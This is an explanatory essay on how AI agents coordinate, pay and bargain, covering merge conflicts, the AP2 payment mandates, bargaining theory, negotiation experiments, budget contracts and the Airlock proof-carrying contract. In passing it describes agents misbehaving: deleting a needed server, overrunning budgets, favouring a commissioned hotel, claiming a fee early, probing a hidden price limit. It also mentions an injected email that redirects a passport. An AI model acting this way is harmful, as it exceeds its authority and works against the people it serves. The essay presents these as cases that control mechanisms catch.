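Subramanian and colleagues examined 577,045 pairs of agent pull requests that were open at the same time. Only 7.4% of the pairs shared a file. In a third of those, the shared files were all documentation, configuration or similar, where conflicts are often trivial. They also found 6,945 pairs with nearly identical titles, which may mean that two agents were doing the same job. About 80% of these shared no files, so comparing files would not have flagged them.

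Two agents' edits can conflict textually even when the agents edit different files. In a sample of 715 pairs, 167 could not merge cleanly, and in 79 of those (47%) the two agents had edited different files. This happens because the agents may start from different versions of the code. Suppose Alice's agent starts from Monday's version of a project and edits `auth.py`, while Bob's agent starts from Thursday's version and edits only `models.py`. If a colleague changed `auth.py` on Wednesday, Bob's copy includes that change, which may conflict with Alice's edit when Git merges the two copies. MPAC's fingerprints should catch this case, because Alice's agent would submit an outdated fingerprint for `auth.py`.

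Git can test a pair of changes for conflicts in about 0.02 seconds, so Subramanian and colleagues recommend testing every pair, but the test requires finished changes. They also tried to predict from titles and descriptions which pairs would edit the same file. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, a language model scored 0.70, or 0.74 with some extra data. An announcement is therefore useful if the agent knows its own plans better than an outsider could guess them.

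Edits can also merge cleanly into a program that may not do what both sides wanted. In one CooperBench run, the agents divided up the lines perfectly and still failed, because they never discussed what values their code should use. An MPAC announcement includes an objective as well as a list of files, but the objective is a sentence. To tell whether two objectives are compatible, a coordinator needs to know what the code does and what each principal would accept, and the announcements don't include that information. MPAC has a category for contradictory goals, but its developers have tested automatic conflict detection only on declared resources such as files.

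### Who decides that two changes clash

He and Yu (2026), in *OpenKedge*, give this kind of clash a formal definition. Their system turns each proposed change $p_i$ into a set of facts $F_i$ that the change would make true. It then applies a relation

$$\text{Conflict}(F_i, F_j) \in \{\text{true}, \text{false}\}$$

which is true if the two sets contain constraints that exclude each other, or would change the same resources in incompatible ways. For example, one agent wants to mark a shop as open and another wants to mark it as closed. A program can recognise this clash as long as somebody has told it that a shop has only one status at a time.

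Alice's and Bob's agents are harder to judge. The fix would make old login tokens stop working, and the refactoring would make all login checks use one shared function. Whether these outcomes exclude each other depends on what is in the function. The definition gives the right answer once someone has worked that out, but it doesn't include a method for doing so.

When the relation is true, He and Yu rank the proposals by who made them:

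$$\text{Priority}(p_i) = \alpha \cdot \text{Authority}(a_i) + \beta \cdot \text{Trust}(a_i)$$

Here $a_i$ is the agent behind the proposal, trust runs from 0 to 1 based on the agent's record, and the system's designer sets the weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The system discards proposals that are too old and refers ties to a person. Suppose the weights are 0.7 and 0.3, both agents have an authority of 2, and the trust scores are 0.6 for Alice's agent and 0.9 for Bob's. Alice's agent scores 1.58 and Bob's 1.67, so Bob's refactoring would go ahead of Alice's security fix. The formula doesn't account for what is at stake in the change itself, so a person would have to write a separate rule for that.

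In He and Yu's prototype, people do write such rules. One forbids an agent to change a business's opening status within an hour of a human changing it if the agent's trust score is below 0.8. The rule is easy to check and protects the human's decision, but whoever wrote it had to foresee the situation. In a cloud-computing scenario, the software instead used a map of which services depend on which. When an agent proposed deleting a server it believed was unused, the software refused because the map showed that other services depended on it.

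Qian and colleagues leave open whether a fixed rule, a language model or a person produces the conflict report, which has the same form in each case. A language model could compare two objectives and identify a contradiction that a list of files would not reveal, but both principals would have to accept its output, and it could miss anything that neither objective mentions. Nikolaev suggests a compromise for future work, in which a small trained model predicts hidden dependencies and a stronger model checks only the cases that remain unclear.

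Tests are the most common way to check whether two agents' changes work together, but they run only after both agents have written their code. They also catch only the problems that the test writers thought of. For CooperBench, experienced engineers wrote the features and the tests, and for each group of features they built a combined solution that passed every test. Yet among the faulty tasks, Du and colleagues found a pair of features for Pillow, an image library, whose descriptions contradict each other. One requires a read-only file to stay read-only when a user saves it under a new name, while the other requires the new file to be writable by default. Even if two agents agreed on every line of code, they could not satisfy both descriptions, so the people who asked for the features would have to decide which requirement to give up.

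## Buying and selling agents with declared limits

Alice's and Bob's agents lost nothing by telling each other which files they wanted to edit. But a buyer who announces the most they would pay will probably end up paying it. Suppose a traveller would pay up to $200 for a night at a hotel that would accept as little as $140. Any price in between would leave both better off, but each side has a reason to hide its limit. The traveller's agent therefore needs a declaration that a payment company can check but the hotel can't read.

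### What the traveller signs

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 to let agents pay on people's behalf. Under version 0.2, which AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* describes, the traveller authorises a purchase with two signed declarations, called mandates, which go to different readers:

| Mandate | Who checks it | What the traveller can limit |
|---|---|---|
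| Checkout mandate | The hotel | Sellers and items |
| Payment mandate | The company that holds the traveller's card details, the card network and the hotel's payment processor | Price, payee, card, payment date and total spending on repeat purchases |

A *closed* mandate approves one exact purchase. An *open* mandate sets conditions for a purchase that the agent has yet to arrange, so the traveller doesn't have to be there at the end. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* sets out the steps for this second case:

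1. The agent drafts two open mandates and tells the traveller what it expects to buy.
2. A trusted screen, run by ordinary code with no language model, displays the mandates. The traveller confirms, for instance with a face scan, and the software signs them. They name the agent's cryptographic key, so no other agent can use them.
3. The agent arranges a booking, and the hotel signs a statement of the room and the price.
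4. The agent signs two closed mandates, which contain a digital fingerprint of the hotel's statement.
5. The company that holds the card details compares the price with the traveller's limit and releases a payment token.
6. The hotel checks that the traveller allowed this room, then takes the payment. The agent receives signed receipts.

The price limit appears only in the payment mandate, and the agent must show each reader only the conditions that reader has to check. The hotel therefore does not need to see the $200 limit. This protection is weaker if a hotel chain processes its own payments, which AP2 allows. The chain would receive the limit only after signing a price, but could use it the next time the same traveller booked.

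The sample in AP2's *Payment Mandate* has a cap of $200 and a purchase at $199, which passes because the check only tests whether the price is within the permitted range. An agent that paid $199 for a room it could have had for $140 would also pass, so a mandate limits overspending but does not prevent poor bargaining.

There are also few standard conditions, and none covers free cancellation, although developers can add a condition if they specify how to test it. If a hotel can't tell whether its room qualifies, it can return an error, and the traveller must then return to confirm. Open mandates should expire as soon as the task allows, and those in the samples last one hour. AP2 also forbids an agent to present another open mandate until it has a receipt showing that the previous attempt failed. This rule should prevent double bookings, but it relies partly on the agent, which AP2 elsewhere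 treats as a potential attacker.

Google added purchases made while the user is absent in version 0.2 of its Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) and donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association for login standards, according to The Paypers' *Google donates Agent Payments Protocol to FIDO Alliance*. Members from Mastercard and Visa chair the FIDO working group that is developing it. Help Net Security's *FIDO Alliance wants to keep AI agents from going rogue* (2026) reports that Mastercard contributed a related framework for recording what users approve. AP2 has many backers, but Lumar (2026), a software vendor that tracks such protocols, listed early pilots and no verified production use by outside companies as of 28 July.

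### A program that sees both limits

AP2 leaves the haggling to other software. Cognizant's *How AI Agents Can Negotiate and Transact on the Open Agentic Web* (2026), from November, describes a demonstration of this missing step, in which a traveller's agent negotiates with an invented hotel called the Seabreeze Inn:

1. The traveller gives the agent the dates, the number of guests and a maximum price. These form the buyer's mandate.
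2. The hotel submits a sealed bid.
3. A program called the Arbiter compares the two and decides whether a deal is possible. It is fixed Python code, so neither side can talk it into anything.
4. The traveller separately approves the deal before any money moves.

The Arbiter found a deal in one run but none in another, which had different dates and a lower maximum. Cognizant keeps language models out of this decision because they might reveal a limit, accept a bad price or concede more than they are authorised to.

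Even a yes-or-no answer reveals something about the hotel's minimum price. If that minimum is a whole number of dollars from $101 to $228, an agent could find it with seven queries, because each answer can halve the remaining range. A "yes" wouldn't commit the traveller, who has yet to approve the deal. The Arbiter therefore restricts repeated negotiations over identical booking conditions. An agent might get around this by changing the number of guests or working through several accounts.

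Cognizant calls the Arbiter a minimum viable implementation and invites developers to improve it. In its description, Cognizant does not explain how the Arbiter sets a price between the two limits. The pricing method largely determines whether either side has a reason to declare its limit honestly.

### Why sealed limits may be false

Suppose the Arbiter sets the price halfway between the two declared limits. If both sides are honest, the traveller pays $170. If the traveller declares a limit of $180 instead of $200, the price falls to $160. The hotel can likewise raise the price by declaring a minimum above its real one. Sealing the declarations hides them from the other side but doesn't prevent either side from misstating its limit.

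Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson analysed this auction in 1983. Let $v$ be the traveller's true limit and $c$ the hotel's, and suppose that each is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The traveller bids $b$ and the hotel asks $a$. They trade at the midpoint if $b$ is at least $a$. In the equilibrium where both declarations follow straight lines,

$$b = \tfrac{2}{3}v + \tfrac{1}{12}, \qquad a = \tfrac{2}{3}c + \tfrac{1}{4}$$

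To see where the first formula comes from, note that the hotel's asks are spread evenly from 1/4 to 11/12. If the traveller raises the bid by a tiny amount, some extra deals go through, each worth $v-b$. But the traveller also pays half of the increase on every deal that would have gone through anyway, and the number of those is proportional to $b-\tfrac14$. The best bid balances the two effects:

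$$v-b=\tfrac12\left(b-\tfrac14\right)$$

Solving this for $b$ gives the formula, and the same reasoning gives the hotel's. Putting both into the condition $b \ge a$ shows that they trade only when

$$v-c \ge \tfrac14$$

Now let the scale run from $100 to $300, so that a quarter of it is $50:

| | Hotel's true minimum is $140 | Hotel's true minimum is $160 |
|---|---|---|
| Traveller's true limit | $200 | $200 |
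| Traveller's bid | $183 | $183 |
| Hotel's ask | $177 | $190 |
| Result | Booked at $180 | No deal |

In the second column, the room stays empty although any price from $160 to $200 would have suited both sides.

If every worthwhile deal went through, the average gain over all pairs of limits would be 1/6. In this equilibrium it is

$$\int_{1/4}^{1} d\,(1-d)\,\mathrm{d}d = \tfrac{9}{64}$$

where $d$ is the difference $v-c$ and $1-d$ is how densely such differences occur. The two sides lose 44% of the worthwhile deals but only 16% of the possible gain, because the deals they lose are the least valuable ones.

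A cleverer Arbiter can't remove this loss. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that no bargaining procedure can do all of the following:

- complete every deal in which the buyer's limit exceeds the seller's
- make honesty each side's best reply to honesty
- leave each side no worse off on average for taking part, whatever its limit
- run without money from outside

The theorem assumes that each side knows only its own limit, that the limits are independent and come from continuous ranges that overlap, and that both sides care only about average gains. It also covers free-form haggling, because a program that takes honest limits and shades them for both sides can reproduce any equilibrium of a haggling process. For limits spread evenly from 0 to 1, Myerson and Satterthwaite also showed that no procedure that meets the last three conditions can achieve average gains above 9/64.

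Designers can still choose which condition to give up. If the traveller paid the hotel's declared minimum and the hotel received the traveller's declared maximum, neither could gain by lying, but somebody would have to contribute the missing $60. A price fixed in advance, which either side may refuse, also removes the incentive to lie. Set at the middle of the scale, it yields an average gain of 1/8, less than the auction's 9/64. Competition also discourages lying, because a hotel that overstates its minimum may lose the booking to another hotel. Rosenschein and Zlotkin could stop some lies about tasks by choosing the right lottery, but under these assumptions any pricing rule that removes the incentive to lie must give up one of the other conditions.

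### How language models bargain

These results describe agents that calculate their best declaration, which a language model may not do. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, tested both the models and a way to hold them to bargaining rules. They write the rules as checks on the messages that agents send over A2A, the protocol for handing over tasks. For a bargaining session in which the sides take turns, the checks include:

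- Each offer has a turn number one higher than that of the previous message.
- The deadline never changes.
- The shares that the two agents claim of any one item don't add up to more than the whole.
- An agent doesn't make an offer that is worse for itself twice in a row without a reason.

A small program between the agents reads each message before delivery. If the traveller's agent tried to extend the deadline, the program would return the message with an error instead of sending it to the hotel. If a message is allowed but suspicious, such as an unexplained concession, the program forwards it with a note attached. The program checks whether a move is allowed, so it would let through a false price limit in the correct format.

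In the main test, two agents divided 100 units of A and 100 units of B. One valued A at 2 points per unit and B at 1, and the other had the opposite values. If each agent takes all of the good it values more, they score 400 points together, while an even split of both goods scores 300. Albayaydh and Zhao ran each arrangement 30 times with two small models from Meta. The shares of possible value are calculated only from runs that ended in a deal.

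| Arrangement | Llama 3.1 8B: deals reached | Share of possible value | Llama 4 Scout: deals reached | Share of possible value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free conversation | 90% | 75% | 93% | 76% |
| Fixed message types | 100% | 76% | 100% | 84% |
| Fixed message types and checks | 100% | 78% | 100% | 83% |

In free conversation, both models did about as well as if they had split everything evenly. Fixed message types clearly helped Scout find better trades, but they helped less with reaching agreement than the table suggests. Albayaydh and Zhao read the three Llama 3.1 conversations scored as failures and found that two had ended in a deal the scoring program missed, so the model's true agreement rate was about 97%.

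The checks made no clear difference to the average value. Albayaydh and Zhao emphasise that the results became more consistent. For Llama 3.1, the standard deviation fell from 15 percentage points to 8, which is probably a real effect. For Scout it fell from 6.6 to 5.8, which could easily be due to chance with 30 runs.

They also held an auction in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, so the best strategy is to bid what the item is worth to you. One bidder valued the item at 90 and the runner-up valued it at 65. The bidder with the higher valuation won every time with both models. Scout bid exactly 90 in all 30 runs, whereas Llama 3.1 did so only once, with bids from 75 to 100. These errors did not affect the result, since any bid above 65 wins at the same price. Against a rival who bid 80, however, a bid of 75 would have lost an item that the bidder valued at 90.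 A company that changed the model behind its agent could therefore change how closely the agent's bids match its true valuation without noticing any difference in who wins.

In a third test, three agents had to divide five tasks and reached agreement in one of 24 attempts, though a flaw in the set-up may partly explain this. Both models are far weaker than the best models of late 2026. Neither completed test reproduced the hotel's situation, where a buyer and a seller each hide a limit and could gain from misstating it.

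Another recent experiment, which Albayaydh and Zhao cite, came closer. Researchers trained language models to trade in pairs when each side had private information. Keeping binding offers separate from free text made it much easier to calculate what an offer was worth. With the same separation, the traveller's agent could discuss the view with the hotel in one channel and commit to $180 in another, where a program could compare the figure with the mandate.

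### Limits on the agent's own spending

Haggling itself costs money, because companies that run language models charge by the token, a word or piece of a word. Ye and Tan (2026), in *Agent Contracts*, describe two research agents that kept asking each other for clarification for eleven days and ran up a bill of $47,000. Their remedy is a contract with seven parts. For the hotel booking, it might contain:

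| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Input | Dates and number of guests |
| Output | A booking confirmation |
| Skills | Searching, messaging hotels, paying |
| Resources | 50,000 tokens and 20 messages |
| Time | 10 minutes |
| Success criteria | A room within the price limit, with free cancellation |
| Termination conditions | Any budget runs out, or the traveller cancels |

An agent can pass parts of its job to other agents, but the budgets it gives them must not total more than its own. A monitor outside the agent records the agent's usage after each action and halts the agent when it reaches a limit, whether or not the agent cooperates. The monitor can't stop a large call partway through, because the number of tokens is known only when the call ends. In one trial, an agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens had used 56,000 by the time the monitor halted it.

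Ye and Tan tested the limits on 70 programming problems, with one agent writing code and another reviewing it. With a contract, the agents used an average of 3,461 tokens per problem, compared with 34,606 without one. They also solved fewer problems, 52.9% compared with 60.0%. The difference was not statistically significant, but a test of this size could easily miss a real loss of a few points. The agents with a contract were allowed three rounds of revision, while the others were allowed six, so the test doesn't show how much of the saving came from the token budget.

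A tight resource limit can also weaken an agent in a negotiation. If the hotel knew that the traveller's agent had only two messages left, it could wait for a concession. The agent may therefore need to keep its resource limit as secret as its price limit.

### Proving that each action keeps the contract

AP2 checks an agent's authority when the agent pays, but a traveller may also care about what happens earlier, such as who receives a copy of their passport. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) proposes requiring an agent to prove, before every action, that the action keeps the contract.

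In their example, a family hires a travel agency's agent to arrange three nights in hotels and a visa. The contract has three clauses that must hold at all times:

- Bookings and fees come to no more than €2,000.
- The passport goes only to the consulate.
- Every hotel has a rating of at least 7 out of 10, from a language model and instructions that both parties fixed when they signed.

The agent works inside a sealed environment called the Airlock, which also holds the passport and a €300 fee. Let $D(s,s')$ mean that an action taken in situation $s$ could lead to situation $s'$, and let $C(s')$ mean that every clause holds in $s'$. For each situation $s$ that fits what the agent can see, the agent has to prove

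$$\forall s'\; \big(D(s,s') \Rightarrow C(s')\big)$$

This says that the clauses will hold whatever the action leads to. Finding a proof may be hard, but checking one is easy, so the agent does the hard part and the Airlock only checks. A sample session goes like this:

1. The agent tries to book the Belvedere, which pays the agency a commission. Nobody has rated the hotel, so no valid proof exists and the Airlock refuses.
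2. The agent requests a rating and receives a 5. It tries again, but the Airlock has recorded the first answer and returns the same 5.
3. It books the Aurora, rated 8, for €900. From then on, it can prove that a booking of up to €1,100 is within the budget, but nothing higher.
4. An email tells the agent to send the passport to a different address. The Airlock refuses, without having to recognise the email as an attack.
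5. The agent claims its fee while the visa is still pending, and the Airlock refuses.
6. Once the consulate has granted the visa and all three nights are booked, the agent proves that the job is done. The Airlock pays the €300 without asking the family.

If the consulate refuses the visa or 30 days pass, the family gets the €300 back. Ciliberto and colleagues prove, with a computer-checked proof, that the clauses hold throughout, even if the agent is malicious. The guarantee depends on accurate descriptions of what each action can do. If a payment service charged more than its description allowed, the family could exceed the budget even though every proof was valid.

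Proofs may also take too long to find, in which case the agent can't act. Ciliberto and colleagues have not yet measured how often this would happen or how much would be lost. They say a fair test must count completed tasks, because a system that refused every action would never break a clause.

### A trip that meets every clause and is useless

Suppose the contract requires a flight and a hotel but doesn't require their dates and cities to match. The agent books a flight to Lisbon on 3 June and a hotel in Porto from 10 June. Both are within the budget, and the hotel has a rating of 8. Every proof is valid, so the Airlock pays the fee even though the family can't use the trip.

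Ciliberto and colleagues use such a mismatch to show that an enforceable agreement may differ from the one the parties meant. Stricter enforcement would not have helped, because the agent broke no clause. A clause requiring a hotel in the arrival city from the day the flight lands would have blocked the second booking, but someone would have had to foresee the need for it.

They suggest that another language-model agent could help people find such gaps before they sign. It would draft the clauses, explain them in ordinary words and search for trips that satisfy every clause but that nobody would want. A family shown the Porto booking as an example would notice the missing clause at once. The same review could reveal clauses that one side slipped in for its own benefit. This suggestion still needs testing.

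A hotel could also write its description to get a high score from the model that rates it, and the Airlock would accept that score. The parties can test the model on misleading descriptions beforehand, but a valid proof shows only that the score was at least 7.

### Which law applies

If something goes wrong after payment, such as a traveller arriving to find that the hotel has given the room away, the signed mandates and receipts show what each side approved. AP2 leaves dispute handling to others.

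The American Arbitration Association, which resolves commercial disputes outside the courts, and the technology company Integra Ledger launched the Legal Context Protocol to fill this gap. According to The Paypers, it adds terms, a governing law and a way to resolve disputes to transactions between agents. For the hotel booking, these might be a cancellation policy, the law of Portugal and a named arbitration service. The protocol works alongside existing payment systems, and any organisation with a web server can adopt it.

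Google, IBM and the retailer Wayfair are among the founding contributors, and the specification and sample software are public. But there is no evidence yet from actual disputes of how well the protocol works. The association also has a stake in the protocol's success, since arbitration is its business.

This kind of escalation complements the Airlock, which can prevent a forbidden payment but can only apply the written clauses. An arbitrator can consider what the family and the agency evidently meant by "a trip", but only after the harm is done, and few people would pay for arbitration over one hotel room.

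### Sharing reasons as well as limits

A declared limit gives the other side only a number to work with. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) argue that agents and institutions need richer descriptions of what people care about. A ranking of options doesn't record why someone prefers one to another, or distinguish an impulse or an addiction from a considered value. Plain text can include the reasons, but it has no agreed structure that would let a program reliably draw conclusions from it. Edelman and colleagues therefore propose structured descriptions of values, which they call thick models of value, and list negotiation as one of five uses.

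If the traveller's agent declares that the trip is for a wedding in Lisbon on 5 June, a hotel that is full that night could suggest a sister hotel near the church. The declared purpose would also expose the mismatched booking in Porto, even without a clause about cities.

Knowing each other's reasons can help agents find deals that their limits alone don't reveal. In Albayaydh and Zhao's test, learning which of the two goods the other preferred was enough for the agents to raise their joint score from 300 to 400. In a hotel booking, the traveller might care most about a late check-out and the hotel about payment in advance.

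Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that their approach is still mostly theoretical, has few working examples and needs several disciplines to cooperate. In bargaining, sharing reasons can also weaken the buyer's position. A hotel that learns of the wedding can infer that the traveller has to be in Lisbon that night and will probably pay more. Reasons are also harder to check than a price. An agent could invent a tight family budget to win a discount, and no card company could verify it. Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem still applies when agents share reasons, because once the two sides have found the best room and terms, they still have to agree on a price while each hides its limit. The traveller's agent might therefore share what matters about the trip, such as the late check-out, but not the $200 limit or the wedding.
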